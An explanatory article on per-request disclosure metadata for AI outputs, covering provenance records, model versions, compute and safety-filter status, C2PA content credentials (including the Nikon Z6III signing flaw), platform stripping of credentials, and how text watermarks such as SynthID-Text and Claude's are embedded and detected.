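# Per-request disclosure metadata for AI systems: provenance, model version, compute and safety-filter status

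## What is per-request disclosure metadata?

Per-request disclosure metadata is a machine-readable record of how an AI system produced one output. A request is one call to the system, consisting of the input someone sends and the output that comes back. Software can attach the record to the output, or store it separately and link the two with an identifier. Proposals for such records cover who produced the output (its provenance), which model version generated it, how much computation the request used, and whether a safety filter acted. AI companies already supply some of this information, each in its own format.

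Two organisations are usually involved in producing a chatbot's answer. The provider develops the AI model and makes it available, and the deployer builds that model into a product. One company can do both, as OpenAI does when someone uses ChatGPT directly. When the provider and deployer are separate companies, each sees only part of how a request was handled, and the user sees less than either.

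### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant on its website, using a model it rents from a provider. At 14:03 on a Tuesday, a customer asks how often to take a medicine. The assistant answers "four times a day", but the instructions on the leaflet in the box are to take it twice a day.

The pharmacy is invented, but the question takes an ordinary route. When the customer types it into the pharmacy's app, the app puts a system prompt in front of it. This prompt contains hidden instructions that the pharmacy wrote, for example to discuss only products it sells and to refer emergencies to a telephone line. The app may also look up passages in a collection of leaflets and add them, a step called retrieval. It then sends all of this to the provider through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one program calls another.

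An input filter at the provider first checks the bundle and can stop the request. The filter is often a classifier, a small model trained to recognise forbidden material. If the request passes, software called a router picks which model or server will handle it. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock service, which can predict how well several models would answer a prompt and choose among them on quality and cost. The chosen model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An output filter then checks the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes this step for a chatbot company that runs each response through an unsafe-text classifier before sending it to the user. An answer that passes goes back to the pharmacy's app, which displays it.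 Services differ, and some have several filters or none.

Any of these steps could have changed the one line of text the customer sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four things a response depends on when the system uses retrieval: the prompt, the retrieved passages, the template that combines them, and the model's configuration. All four can change from week to week. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 122 studies on accountability for language models, notes that providers update models, filters and system prompts after release, and that deployers change their documents and prompt logic. An investigator who repeats the question on Friday may therefore be testing a different assistant from the one that answered on Tuesday.

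### The four kinds of fact

Provenance is the origin of an output. *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reduces it to two questions: which system generated the output, and whether AI or another digital tool altered it. For the pharmacy's answer, provenance consists of the provider, the deployer and the time.

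Model version needs its own field because a model's name often doesn't identify it. Many deployers call a model by an alias, a name whose underlying version the provider can change, rather than by a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version. For example, in the fairness audit *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), researchers gave language models a business pitch and a profile of its founder, asked for an investment decision in euros, and repeated the exercise in later waves. In the first wave, their software did not store which model had served each call. The answers returned under the name gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model, later changed. The researchers had kept the prompt and could rule it out as the cause. But without the missing record, which no later measurement can recover, they could not tell which mechanism behind the name was responsible. They suggest a change of version only as an interpretation.

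The amount of computation matters because providers let the same model use more or less of it on a question. Schmalbach notes that two responses from one named model can come from different compute conditions, with different costs and evaluation results. A record can give the effort setting, the number of tokens or the processing time, all of which are proxies for the computation performed. Token counts measure text, and processing time depends on the hardware as well as the work done.

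Safety-filter status shows whether a classifier or rule blocked, changed or rerouted the request or its output. It matters for ordinary errors as well as dangerous requests. If an output filter had cut a sentence about the maximum dose from the pharmacy's answer, the customer would have received bad advice even though the model had written good advice. A report that no filter acted is also useful, because it rules out one possible cause of an error.

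### An example record

The record below is one that the pharmacy's request might have left behind. Every value in it is invented.

| Field | Invented value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | req-7f3a91 | Link between output and record |
| Time served | Tuesday 1 December 2026, 14:03:27 | Provenance |
| Provider | Example AI | Provenance |
| Deployer | Example Pharmacy | Provenance |
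| Model requested | examplechat-latest (an alias) | Model version |
| Model served | examplechat-2026-11-20 (a snapshot) | Model version |
| Reasoning effort | Low | Compute |
| Tokens | 1,840 in, 62 out | Compute |
| Input filter | No action | Safety-filter status |
| Output filter | No action | Safety-filter status |

This metadata gives a pharmacist some help in investigating the complaint. The app requested the "latest" model and received a snapshot dated 20 November, so if the pharmacy ran its own tests in October, it tested an earlier version. The model ran at low effort, a setting the pharmacy could raise. No filter acted on the answer.

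None of the ten fields contains the question, the answer, the system prompt or the retrieved passages. If the app had looked up the leaflet for a different strength of tablet, every field might still have the same value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for the record to also identify the retrieved passages, the documents they came from, and the similarity scores that led the software to pick them. A fuller record would explain more errors, but it would also hold more of what a customer told a pharmacy about their health.

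### Where the record can live

One place to put this metadata is inside the content, as a content credential or a watermark. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, which anyone with the file and suitable software can read. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content, which only software with the right key can detect. According to NTIA, a signature leaves the content unchanged, so people can reproduce the content without it, whereas a watermark stays in the content but may yield only a statistical score, especially for text. Neither helps the pharmacy's customer much, because copying a sentence out of a chat window leaves any attached data behind, and a watermark in so short an answer could at most suggest that an AI system wrote it.

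A second place for this metadata is the response that the provider returns to the deployer, which contains the answer along with fields that the deployer's software can read. OpenAI's API responses, for instance, include the processing time in milliseconds. The customer sees these fields only if the pharmacy chooses to display them. Schmalbach proposes a compact per-answer record called a route receipt, with only short labels for end users, such as a note that a safety restriction applied, and the fullest version reserved for auditors.

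A provider or deployer can also keep the record in a log, a time-ordered file of events, and send out only an identifier. OpenAI puts a unique request identifier in its response headers and advises customers to log it so that its support staff can trace a problem later. Outsiders can read the log only with permission from the company that keeps it or with a legal power to inspect it.

Different parties hold these logs. Chaturvedi and colleagues assign application logs and retrieval records to the developer of the application, audit trails to the organisation that deploys it, and model documentation to the provider. They conclude that no single actor has a complete view. The identifier could link these records. If the pharmacy prints req-7f3a91 beneath the answer, the customer can quote it in a complaint, and both companies can find the same event. Without it, someone has to match the complaint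 to a log entry by the time and the wording.

### How it differs from a model card

AI companies already publish documentation about their models, usually as model cards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, describes model cards and system cards as information about how a model or system was trained and evaluated. A system card covers a whole system, often several models working together. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* adds that some companies present such facts in the style of a nutrition label. All of these documents describe a product, so the same card applies to every answer the product gives.

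A model card for the pharmacy's snapshot might report how often the model errs on medical questions, but it could not show whether that snapshot answered the customer. Schmalbach, whose time of day the pharmacy example borrows, argues that a developer cannot learn from model cards, governance frameworks or research on routing what served a request "at 14:03 on Tuesday". Before chatbots, work on the provenance of scientific computing already separated planned steps from the record of what ran. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a paper on an AI research assistant that keeps its own notebook, recounts this work. Chaturvedi and colleagues think the main weakness of model cards is that they describe a release, while the deployed system may have changed since then through further training, new documents or new prompts.

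The two kinds of document work best together. The version field in a per-request record identifies which card to read, and the card describes the tests that version went through.

### A true record of a wrong answer

The dose could be wrong even if every value in the pharmacy's record were accurate. "No action" in the output-filter row means that a classifier found nothing it was built to detect, and a mistaken dosing interval looks much like a correct one. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that "a policy-compliant hallucination passes a guardrail", where a hallucination is a fluent statement without factual support. Checking the answer would require the leaflet or a pharmacist.

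The leaflet settles this case, but others are harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls, whose doctor is considering the blood thinner warfarin. The drug lowers her risk of a stroke but could raise her risk of internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor needs time to judge an AI system's answer about her, and disclosing the model version or compute would not shorten that work.

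*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for recording single decisions by AI systems, keeps separate records for a decision (such as to release or block an output), the instruction that follows, the action a system then attempts, and the effect someone observes. Evidence of one stage does not establish the next. In the pharmacy example, a record that the provider released the answer does not show that the app received it, and evidence that the app received it does not show that the app displayed it. A screenshot of the answer on the customer's phone does not show that releasing it was correct. Each record also includes a statement of what it does not cover, so that readers are less likely to infer too much from it.

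The record itself may also be false. Abak observes that a company with a valid signing key can sign an untrue report and leave out events it would rather not mention. A signature shows only who vouched for a statement and whether anyone altered it afterwards.

### From labelling content to investigating incidents

Early policy work on disclosing facts about AI outputs was mostly about distinguishing synthetic content from real content. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024) treats accountability as a chain in which disclosures feed independent evaluations, and evaluations feed consequences such as liability and regulation. Its chapter on AI outputs covers deepfakes, watermarks, signed metadata and social media labels, and warns that authenticated content may still be false. It connects these tools to accountability because they help people recognise AI outputs, report harm,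 and hold developers, deployers and users responsible. The chapter calls for disclosure of an output's origin and alteration, but does not discuss the computation behind an answer or the action of a safety filter.

By late 2025 the emphasis had moved towards investigating harms after they occurred. In the second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that tools for tracing models and outputs can help establish origin, investigate incidents and put accountability mechanisms into practice. They add that knowing which model was involved can inform the response to a harm. They also describe proposed frameworks for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) with identifiers fine enough to distinguish two conversations with the same model, which comes close to a record for each request. They judge these frameworks too new to assess, and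 they report that people can remove or forge watermarks and provenance signals with fairly simple methods.

There is no common format yet. Chaturvedi and colleagues, whose literature search ran to the end of March 2026, describe logging as a mature practice. They call output-level provenance, meaning a record of version, prompt, retrieved material, configuration and uncertainty for each output, "emerging", and they find no standardised schema for it. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a separate 2026 survey that found no shared scheme for what a run by an AI agent should record. A pharmacy that buys from two providers therefore has to reconcile two sets of field names, and it cannot assume that "low" effort at one company is similar to "low" effort at the other.

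## How do content credentials record a file's origin?

Provenance has the most developed open standard of the four kinds of fact in a per-request record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the format for content credentials, which software can attach to images, video, audio and documents. Six companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the format in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The coalition has since grown to hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the camera maker Nikon.

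### How software builds a credential

Suppose the pharmacy asks an image generator for a picture of a shop on a tree-lined street to use in a leaflet. The generator is Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5, a fictional product from C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper on labelling AI content under version 2.4 of the standard.

Once the image exists, Fabrikam's software writes a manifest, which is the technical name for a content credential. The manifest contains assertions, or statements about the file, and one of them must record how the file was made. For a new AI image, this assertion gives the time, the tool and a source type. The source type is a label from a vocabulary kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. An image generated entirely by an AI model gets the label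 "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".

Another assertion contains a hash of the image. A hash is a number that software calculates from a file by a fixed procedure. SHA-256, a common procedure that the standard uses, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. C2PA considers it practically impossible that two different files would have the same hash. The hash therefore ties the manifest to this image, a link that C2PA calls a hard binding.

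The software then calculates a hash of each assertion, lists these hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim. A digital signature depends on two linked keys, both large numbers. Fabrikam keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the claim. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to create a new one.

This nesting exposes tampering. If someone edits the image to put a rival's name on the shop sign, the image's hash changes and no longer matches the one in the assertion. The forger can write the new hash into the assertion, but then the assertion no longer matches the claim. Changing the claim to match invalidates the signature, and only the holder of Fabrikam's private key can make a new one.

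The forger could still sign the altered version with a different key, so a reader needs to know whose key it is. This information comes from a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (a company that checks identities) vouches that a public key belongs to a particular signer. Websites use the same kind of certificate to prove their identity to a browser. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities whose certificates checking software should accept. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) also describes a conformance programme, which assesses certificate authorities and the products that create or check credentials. C2PA publishes the names of those that pass.

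A content credential can still be verified after its certificate expires. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a separate authority can add a trusted time-stamp, which software can use years later to confirm that the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

### Which fields identify the model

The white paper's examples include several fields that could go into a per-request record.

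| Field | Example in the white paper | Status for a new AI image |
|---|---|---|
| Time of creation | 15 March 2026, 14:30 | Required |
| Software agent | Fabrikam Text2Image, version 3.5 | Required |
| Source type | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Required |
| Model name | ExampleDiffusion v4 | Optional |
| Model identifier | A web address for the model | Optional |
| Human oversight level | prompt_guided | Optional |
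| Generation settings | Random seed, 50 inference steps | Optional |

The software agent is the tool, which may keep the same version number when the company changes the underlying model. The model name and identifier do identify the model, but they belong to an optional assertion called the AI disclosure, in which only the general type of model, such as "diffusion", is mandatory. A credential can therefore meet the minimum requirements without identifying the exact version of the model.

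Generation settings offer a rough measure of compute. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps, and each step runs the model again, so 50 steps need about twice the computation of 25. The manifest can also hold the prompt, although C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data. The white paper gives no field for safety-filter status. The standard allows custom assertions, so a company could add one for this status, but other companies' software might not be able to interpret it.

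The credentials that AI companies describe publicly contain much less than this. When The Washington Post examined a video from OpenAI's Sora app in October 2025, the credential contained the app's name, OpenAI's name as the issuer and a statement that generative AI had made the clip. The version of Sora for developers attached no credential. Google Cloud's *Content Credentials*, a product documentation page, describes credentials with information about the creation process, the tools and the edits.

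Anthropic attaches content credentials to image files such as PNG and JPEG. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support them, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the page for Anthropic's free checking tool, describes the credential as a small signed note that Claude may have made or processed the file. The note contains no identifying information about the user. The description also doesn't mention a model version, so an investigator could not count on learning which of the 19 models was involved.

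Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its Meta AI tool uses a simpler method. It writes the IPTC label into an image's ordinary metadata, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a post about platform tests in March 2026. No signature protects that label, and anyone with a metadata editor can change it.

### What happens when someone edits the file

The pharmacy's designer now opens the picture in an editing program and uses an AI tool to erase a tree. If the program supports C2PA, it keeps the old manifest and adds a new one. The new manifest lists the original picture as an ingredient, describes the edit and labels it as the work of an AI tool. It can also mark the edited area. In the white paper's example, which also removes a tree, the record gives a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 pixels high that viewing software can draw over the image.

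If the designer adds a logo from another file, the logo is also recorded as an ingredient, along with its credential if it has one. C2PA compares the resulting record to a family tree that can go back to the creation of every part. A logo without a credential can still get a source label, but the only support for that label is the claim of whoever signs the finished leaflet.

Readers can fully check only the newest manifest. The finished leaflet usually doesn't contain the original files, so nobody can recalculate their hashes from it. The editing program checks each ingredient when the designer adds it and stores the result, which later readers have to trust.

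Programs that don't support C2PA leave gaps in this history. If the designer crops the picture in one of them, the old hash no longer matches the file, and the manifest has no entry for the crop. If the designer then opens the cropped picture in a program that supports C2PA and exports it, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop without describing it.

### What a valid signature shows

As with other signed records, a valid credential shows who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but it does not show that its statements are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report on credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, warn that a manifest can pass every check and still contain arbitrary statements. Their credibility depends on the signer, which is normally a company's software or device rather than a named person.

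Accurate statements can mislead as well. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail in a genuine photograph. The tool correctly signs a statement that AI modified the image, and a website then labels it "AI-modified". This gives people who would rather not believe the photograph a reason to dismiss it. To address this, Young and colleagues propose showing a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed. In a more ordinary example from Anthropic, people use Claude to convert or translate files, so a file can carry Claude's mark even though its content came from somewhere else.

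Nikon's credentials failed in a more basic way in 2025. That August, new firmware for the company's Z6III camera introduced a C2PA service for media organisations and other users who need a high level of trust. Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, soon found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one picture, could combine a signed photograph with an unsigned one and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

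Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's own file format and grafted the data onto a file from a second Z6III that lacked C2PA. Using the multiple-exposure mode, he got the C2PA camera to sign an exact digital copy of the AI image, and the signature passed validation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) points out that suspending the service had only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But revoking a certificate has no effect on a site that doesn't check for revocations, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites went on accepting the false images.

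The signature on the pug picture was mathematically correct, but the camera had signed the image without establishing that its own sensor captured it. AI companies are less exposed to this problem because they can generate and sign an image on their own servers. Young and colleagues think signatures made this way can support high confidence, and that those from ordinary offline cameras can do so only if the makers add a secure enclave, an isolated part of the chip that protects the key. A secure server makes it hard for a customer to obtain a false signature, but the provider could still sign the wrong model name because it controls both the model and the key.

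### Whether credentials survive posting

A credential stored inside a file can be removed. Converting the file, re-saving it or uploading it to a social network can strip the credential out, and a screenshot doesn't include it.

In October 2025 The Washington Post tested whether social platforms preserve content credentials. Its reporters generated a clip with Sora, confirmed that the credential was present, and posted the clip to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential, including those of companies on C2PA's steering committee. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description that they had to click to open, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI. One clip from one generator is a small sample.

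Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. It measured whether viewers saw a label, not whether the credential survived. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos.

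Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports better results everywhere except Instagram. IPTC then partly explained the differences.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What IPTC found |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised C2PA data from Google and OpenAI, missed Meta's label |
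| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's C2PA data and Meta's label, missed Google's C2PA data |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all OpenAI content, missed Meta's label |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's label |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Appeared to read Meta's kind of label but not C2PA data |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three companies, which fits their score of 67%. Google and OpenAI both used the C2PA standard, but in different versions, and Pinterest's software could not interpret Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that AI companies attach both the C2PA manifest and the simpler label.

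A file may carry a credential even when a platform shows no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes and don't always display it. A platform can also use the credential to add an AI label and then discard the credential. Viewers would learn that AI was involved, but an investigator who downloaded the file would not find the time, tool and any model version that the credential had recorded.

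### Recovering a lost credential

C2PA addresses stripping with durable content credentials, which keep a copy of the manifest outside the file. When Fabrikam makes the pharmacy's picture, it also stores the manifest in an online repository and embeds a reference number in the image as a hidden watermark. If a social network later strips the manifest from the file, software that can read the watermark recovers the number and fetches the stored copy.

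Software can also find the same manifest by using a fingerprint, which requires no hidden mark. Like the hash in the manifest, a fingerprint is a number calculated from the image, but it stays the same or similar after small changes to the image. The software searches a database for a near match, which can produce errors because two different images can have matching fingerprints.

Young and colleagues assessed how well these methods work together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the file on secure servers, uses all three methods, and keeps databases that connect them. They listed 60 combinations of results that checking software might encounter after various errors and attacks. Only 20 justified high confidence, and these reduced to two situations: either the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file, or the manifest is gone but the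 watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches.

Both situations require an exact match, which limits what recovery can do on social media. A platform that compresses a picture changes its data, so the stored hash no longer matches even though the picture looks the same. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the software can no longer show that nobody altered the content. Young and colleagues advise against showing such results to the public, who might trust them too much, but would let forensic investigators see them. They would likewise treat fingerprints as leads that a person should check by hand.

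That distinction is useful in incident investigations. If a harmful image is circulating and its watermark leads to a stored manifest, the investigator has a probable provider and time of creation, and can ask the provider for its logs. This lead is worth following even if it is uncertain. But Young and colleagues expect that, for now, most files will have no manifest, watermark or fingerprint match, and that the most capable attackers, such as governments, could defeat all three methods. Their assessment is more credible because Microsoft helped to found C2PA and has little reason to exaggerate these limits.

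Recovery also requires a tool that can read the watermark, and such tools are scarce. After new rules took effect in California and the European Union in August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS surveyed 13 AI companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Among the others, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator.

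### Why chat text carries no credential

The pharmacy's answer about the dose was text in a chat window, which has nowhere to put a manifest. Image files, PDFs and Office documents can hold one alongside their content, but a copied sentence is only a string of characters, perhaps with some formatting.

Since December 2025, the C2PA specification has included a way to hide a manifest in plain text using variation selectors, invisible characters that normally select between different forms of a visible character. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can turn each byte of the manifest into one invisible character. These characters should survive copying and pasting.

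The method has serious drawbacks. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add about 5,000 invisible characters to the pharmacy's answer of "four times a day". The hash would also stop matching if the customer corrected a comma. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode text standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They add that the committee has abandoned or discouraged earlier attempts to hide information in text. According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements the method, C2PA itself reserves it for cases where no other kind of embedding is feasible.

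Signing every chat message would also be a burden. C2PA advises companies to create manifests as rarely as they can, at events such as the creation or export of a file, because each manifest needs a signature and may require a call to an online service. Anthropic uses credentials only for files. For text, its models embed a watermark in the words themselves, which can survive copying.

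## How much can a watermark say about an output?

The text watermark in Claude's answers consists of the word choices, so it needs no hidden characters and readers cannot see it. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists watermarking as one of five approaches to identifying AI text.

### How word choices can hold a pattern

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number usually determines which one appears.

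Watermarking replaces that random number with one calculated by a fixed procedure from a secret key and the last few words. The words still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text fits it. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game proceeds as usual, but someone who knows pi could recognise its digits in the list of moves.

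Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, proposed this kind of watermark in 2022. Claude's version follows SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software first calculates a seed from the key and the previous four tokens. It then uses the seed to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round.

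With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. Words can repeat, so the eight might be "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once. The software pairs them at random, and the candidate in each pair with the higher score for round one goes through. Ties are broken at random. The software then pairs the four winners for round two, using the second set of scores, and the last two for round three. The winner becomes the next word of the answer.

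The scores change whenever the previous four tokens change, so "grey" may score higher than "overcast" in one sentence and lower in the next. When each match has two candidates, every word keeps its original probability on average across all possible seeds. Matches with more candidates leave a stronger mark but distort the model's choices. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates for each word, but software can calculate the result without drawing them all.

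Google tested the method on live users of its Gemini chatbot before adopting it. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side had no significant preference. Watermarking also added little time, raising the time per token on one open model from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

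These results are good evidence that marking doesn't make answers noticeably worse. The detector's reliability is a separate matter and depends heavily on the text.

### How a detector scores a text

A detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recalculates the scores each token would have had in the tournament and averages them. The average is about 0.5 in unmarked text, where the scores behave like coin flips, and higher in marked text, because tokens with a score of 1 won more of their matches.

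Suppose, for simplicity, that each word gets a single score of 0 or 1. If a text has T words and a total score of S, the detector can calculate:

z = (S − T/2) / √(T/4)

The numerator is how far the total exceeds T/2, the value expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on another text watermark, gives a more general form of this formula for SynthID-Text that allows other means and standard deviations.

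If marking raises the average score per word to 0.6, a text of 100 words scores about 60. Unmarked texts of that length would average 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so z is 2. A marked text of 400 words scores about 240 against an expected 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so z is 4. About 2% of unmarked texts reach a z of 2 by luck, but only about 3 in 100,000 reach 4.

The table shows how often this simplified detector would find the watermark if its threshold wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. The first row uses 62 tokens, the length of the pharmacy's answer in the example record, and treats each token as a word.

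| Words | Average score if marked | Average z | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 37 | 1.6 | About 20% |
| 100 | 60 | 2.0 | About a third |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 4.0 | About 95% |

OpenAI's results for its own watermark are similar. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, also with a target of 1% false alarms.

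### Why facts and code are hard to mark

Length helps only if the model has real choices to make. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". All the candidates in the tournament would be the same word, and the winner's score would again be as random as a coin flip. Dathathri and colleagues describe this in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is, and the mark gets weaker as the text's entropy falls.

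Code has the same problem, because a program may stop working if the model picks a different term. Anthropic says the mark can still appear where the choice is arbitrary, such as in code comments. OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics than for psychology, according to Rijo. The pharmacy's answer is short and factual. The model could vary the sentence around the dose but had little freedom over the dose itself.

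Detection also varies by language. OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official languages of the European Union and measured detection in each. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection rates ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for weaker languages, and doing so improved detection in those below 60%.

Watermarking may be harder with better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content allows for some of these limits by not requiring watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, so the pharmacy's answer would be exempt.

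### How often a positive result is wrong

The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how many of the texts carry a watermark. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 texts, 500 of which are watermarked. A detector that finds 90% of watermarked texts correctly flags 450. It also flags 1% of the 9,500 unmarked texts, which adds 95 false alarms. About 17% of the 545 flagged texts therefore have no watermark.

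If only 50 of the 10,000 texts were marked, the same detector would correctly flag 45 texts and wrongly flag about 95 to 100, so most of its flags would be wrong.

A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more marked texts. If all the texts had 400 words and the simplified detector required a z of 4, it would probably flag none of the 9,500 unmarked texts, but it would find only about half of the 500 marked ones. *TextSeal* warns that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. It favours a score with a calculable false-positive rate over a trained classifier, whose results depend on the texts in its training data. The formula for the false-positive rate still needs testing on real documents, because it treats every score as an independent coin flip, and a text that repeats a phrase can repeat the same scores.

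### What Claude's watermark shows

Anthropic began rolling out its text watermark in August 2026, when the EU's marking rules took effect. Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August onwards carry it from their first day. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. It covers the Claude app, the API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Claude Tag, as well as supported models that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

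Older models followed over the autumn. By early December, all 19 models on Anthropic's list supported text watermarks on the company's own products. For six older models, customers may unintentionally make the mark unreliable by changing sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words.

A detected mark shows that Claude was probably involved with the text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The absence of a mark does not confirm that a person wrote the text. The detector also cannot recognise text from another company's model, which would use a different key or method.

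Early press coverage focused on human writing that Claude had only improved. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) objected that the watermark flags proofread text, which the law exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could put an AI signature on their own releases by having Claude clean up, format or translate them.

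The objection is weak for light proofreading. Anthropic explained on 14 August that the mark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas will often leave too little to detect. The objection is stronger for translation, because Claude chooses every word of the new version. If the pharmacy had Claude translate a leaflet that a pharmacist wrote in German, the English version would carry the mark. An investigator who took the mark as proof of AI authorship would wrongly blame Claude for any error in the pharmacist's original.

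Few people can run this check. In August, Anthropic promised a detection API, which was in private preview by early December. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it if they must check marks on their own Claude outputs to comply with the law, so the pharmacy might qualify but its customer would not.

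### What OpenAI and Google mark

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it released one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the method had been ready for about a year while the company debated it internally. OpenAI's 5 October 2026 post, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, announced a watermark in response to the EU law and said the technology had "significant limitations".

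The new method, textGrain, uses more randomness than SynthID-Text does. It prepares several adjusted versions of the model's next-token probabilities. Each version favours different tokens, but their average matches the original probabilities. The secret key selects one version, and the model then makes a fresh random draw from it. OpenAI wanted this extra randomness so that the same prompt would still produce varied answers.

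OpenAI's coverage is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI applies its text watermark to ChatGPT in the EU, and API customers anywhere can turn it on for their own projects. If the pharmacy uses an OpenAI model through the API, the model's answers carry the watermark only if the pharmacy has turned it on.

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini chat products since 2024. The United Nations University notes that Google has four kinds of content to watermark because Gemini, unlike Claude, also produces audio and video. Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software that developers can add to their own models.

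| Content | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Watermark, worldwide | Watermark for ChatGPT in the EU; optional in the API | Watermark in Gemini chat products |
| Images | Content credential | Content credential and watermark | Watermark |
| Audio | Not generated | Watermark | Watermark |
| Video | Not generated | Sora discontinued | Watermark |

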